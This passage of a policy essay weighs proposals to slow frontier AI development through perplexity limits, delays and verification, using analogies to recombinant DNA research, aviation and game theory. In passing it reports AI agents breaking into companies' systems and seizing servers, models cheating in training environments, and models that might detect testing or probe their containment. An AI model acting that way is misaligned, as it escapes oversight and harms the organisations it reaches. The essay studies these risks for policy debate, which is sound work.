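| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness. Kaplan is more concerned that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach a model to cheat. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, so capability might jump as soon as the limit was lifted.

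A company could also cheat a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and so predicts ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit. They still think a limit would be better than none, as part of a larger system. Kaplan also prefers to combine several measures, including benchmarks of fully trained models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next. A combination would be harder to game than a single number, but competing companies would also find it harder to agree on.

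### What developers would do with the time

In 2023, Amodei opposed a pause because he couldn't see what anyone would do with it. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks it is worth slowing down to study today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

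OpenAI has long made a related case for what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system of limited ability, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies what it learns to the next one. There is good evidence that this teaches developers things they wouldn't otherwise have learned. OpenAI's existing tests missed failures that its staff saw once they used a long-running model, and Anthropic learned about bad training environments partly from models that had begun to cheat in them. But developers learn only from failures they notice, and Anthropic took up to three months to notice that its models had broken into real companies.

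Whether to wait can be put as a simple comparison. Let q be the chance of an irreversible disaster if developers go ahead now, r the chance if they wait, L the loss from the disaster and C the cost of waiting. Waiting is worthwhile if:

(q − r) × L > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would do harm equal to losing 100 years of AI's benefits, and that a delay would lose two years of them. If waiting cut the risk of disaster from 5% to 1%, it would save four years of benefits on average, more than the two lost. If it cut the risk only from 5% to 4%, it would save one year on average, less than the two lost. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how much developers reduce the risk during it, even when the initial risk is the same.

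People who fear human extinction would put L far higher, and then even a tiny reduction in risk could justify a long delay. But a delay in which nobody learns anything has only drawbacks, however large L is. The best time to slow down would be when models are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet capable enough to do irreparable damage. Amodei thinks that time is now. If the danger is growing faster than he thinks, developers might already have too little of that time left for careful study.

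### Recombinant DNA and aviation

Biologists once paused some of their experiments before anything had gone wrong. In July 1974, a group led by biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. At a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, researchers agreed most of the work could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned this principle into detailed guidelines in 1976.

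The containment was partly physical, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, and partly biological, using bacteria so weakened that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. Officials relaxed the rules as experience showed that the risks were lower than many had feared, and genetic engineering later flourished.

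This is encouraging for anyone who wants safeguards first, and it shows that a pause can end. To resume the research, people had to settle what level of containment each kind of experiment needed, but they didn't have to prove the research harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic try to do something similar with capability thresholds.

The comparison fails in several ways. An AI agent might search for flaws in its containment, which a bacterium doesn't do. Researchers can still experiment with a weakened bacterium, but an AI agent too weak to be dangerous lacks much of what customers pay for. The postponed experiments were also a fairly well-defined group, whereas autonomy is a matter of degree. Much of the research in 1974 was done at universities that depended on public money, so the government could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants. AI companies get their money from customers and investors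 who mostly want them to go faster.

Airlines, by contrast, carried passengers for decades while engineers were still discovering how aircraft fail. After two Comet jets broke up in flight in 1954, investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue around openings in the pressurised cabin, and manufacturers learned to design against it. Arnold Barnett, an MIT statistician, and Jan Reig Torra have calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk per boarding fell about 39-fold while flying grew enormously.

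Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador* reports that Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wants AI to follow civil aviation, with strict safety rules and compulsory incident reporting, but without slowing innovation. Modern aviation learns from crashes, but it also does a good deal of safety work first, because regulators must approve a new design before it carries passengers.

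Learning from accidents also works for aviation because a crash is limited and visible. It doesn't spread to other aircraft, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and flight recorders. Regulators can ground every plane of a type, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An aircraft design also stays in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects millions of later flights, while a leading AI model may be out of date before the investigation ends. Aviation is therefore a reasonable guide to AI errors such as deleted files and wrong refunds, but not to failures that must not happen even once.

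### Whether careful developers would lose the lead

If one company slows down, its rivals may simply overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation in terms of a well-known problem from game theory. In this example with invented payoffs, higher numbers are better:

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
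| Company A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Companies A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2, although each could have had 3 if both had slowed down. But suppose that racing while the other slows down is dangerous enough to cut the racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as it expected the other to do so, and they would need a way to check on each other. OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

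Outsiders can't currently check whether AI companies delay development as they say they do. In November, Anthropic said it had put off training its next base model until January and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later ones more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can see whether it keeps to the new one. Evaluators embedded in the company could fix this if they had enough access and were free to publish what they found.

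In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself at all. He notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Whatever its motives, a leading company could benefit from rules that slow everyone down, because they would preserve its lead.

Amodei's own strategy has a similar tension. He hopes for a "race to the top" in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers, leading rivals to copy them, but he grants that staying in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

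The same worry applies between countries. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer, so the US may never decide that its lead is large enough to slow down.

Slowing down may also reduce the American lead less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely, for example by training on their models' answers. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or research methods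 would reduce the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

However, holding back releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, and OpenAI's agents did their damage before release. The estimates also assume that Chinese developers couldn't find other ways to advance. If they did, a delay could raise the overall risk. In the earlier example, waiting cut the risk of disaster from 5% to 1%. Suppose the delay also gave a less careful rival, with a 9% risk of disaster, a 50% chance of taking the lead. The average risk would then be 5%, the same as without the delay.

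Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a general slowdown, according to Xataka. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, said development comes first. He would still restrict systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals, a concern that overlaps with what Amodei and Pachocki fear most.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI calls for exceptional measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations took that long to adapt. They also distinguished capability from power, arguing that a system can affect only what people let it reach, however well it reasons. Businesses, they argued, have good reasons to be slow to give dangerous jobs to unreliable software. Kapoor later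 worked on the Princeton reliability study, which gives businesses further reasons for caution.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society resilient, so that it can absorb harm and recover from it. For instance, they would rather strengthen defences against hacking than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would create single points of failure. The Hugging Face breach partly supports their view, since the company's own monitoring caught the attack and its investigators depended on an open-weight model.

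Defenders may also have little time to respond. In the breach, OpenAI's agents took control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Adoption has been fast in software, where AI came to write about 90% of the proposed changes at the company studied by He and colleagues. And resilience helps only if society can recover, so it doesn't address the concerns of people who expect irreversible harm.

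The disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend containing AI with established engineering methods, such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving a system no more access than it needs. They reject drastic restrictions on development that are based on speculative risks. A company that followed their advice could have prevented most of the 2026 incidents.

### Whether AI can do the safety work

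Many developers hope that AI will speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. If it does, there would be less need to slow down. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) tested part of this hope in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

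That result is impressive, but it applies to problems that people have already identified and can measure. An agent can try a remedy, check the score and try again. It can't do this for a failure nobody has thought of. A remedy that works in a small model also may not work in a leading one, which may detect that it is being tested.

Choosing what to research is harder to automate. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 70%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The experts could be wrong about which proposals are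 better, but these results show no sign that models get better at judging safety research as they become more capable.

The work that AI can't do limits how much AI can speed up safety research. Suppose AI does half of the research in a tenth of the time, while people do the other half at their old speed. The research then takes 55% as long (50% + 5%), so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, safety research would only double in speed. METR thinks capability progress at Anthropic has already sped up by roughly that much, so AI would have to take over more than half of the work for safety research to speed up more than capability progress has.

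People also have to check the results, and some of the models doing the research may need monitoring themselves. METR faced this problem when it investigated the Hugging Face attack with help from a model that had been involved in it. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but he thinks progress there is unlikely to be fast enough to make it safe to accelerate pretraining as much as possible.

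Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* summarises a more hopeful plan from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. People would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead that misaligned ones couldn't endanger the world. Barak thinks developers aren't on course to achieve this. By Mowshowitz's account, the plan would also require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.
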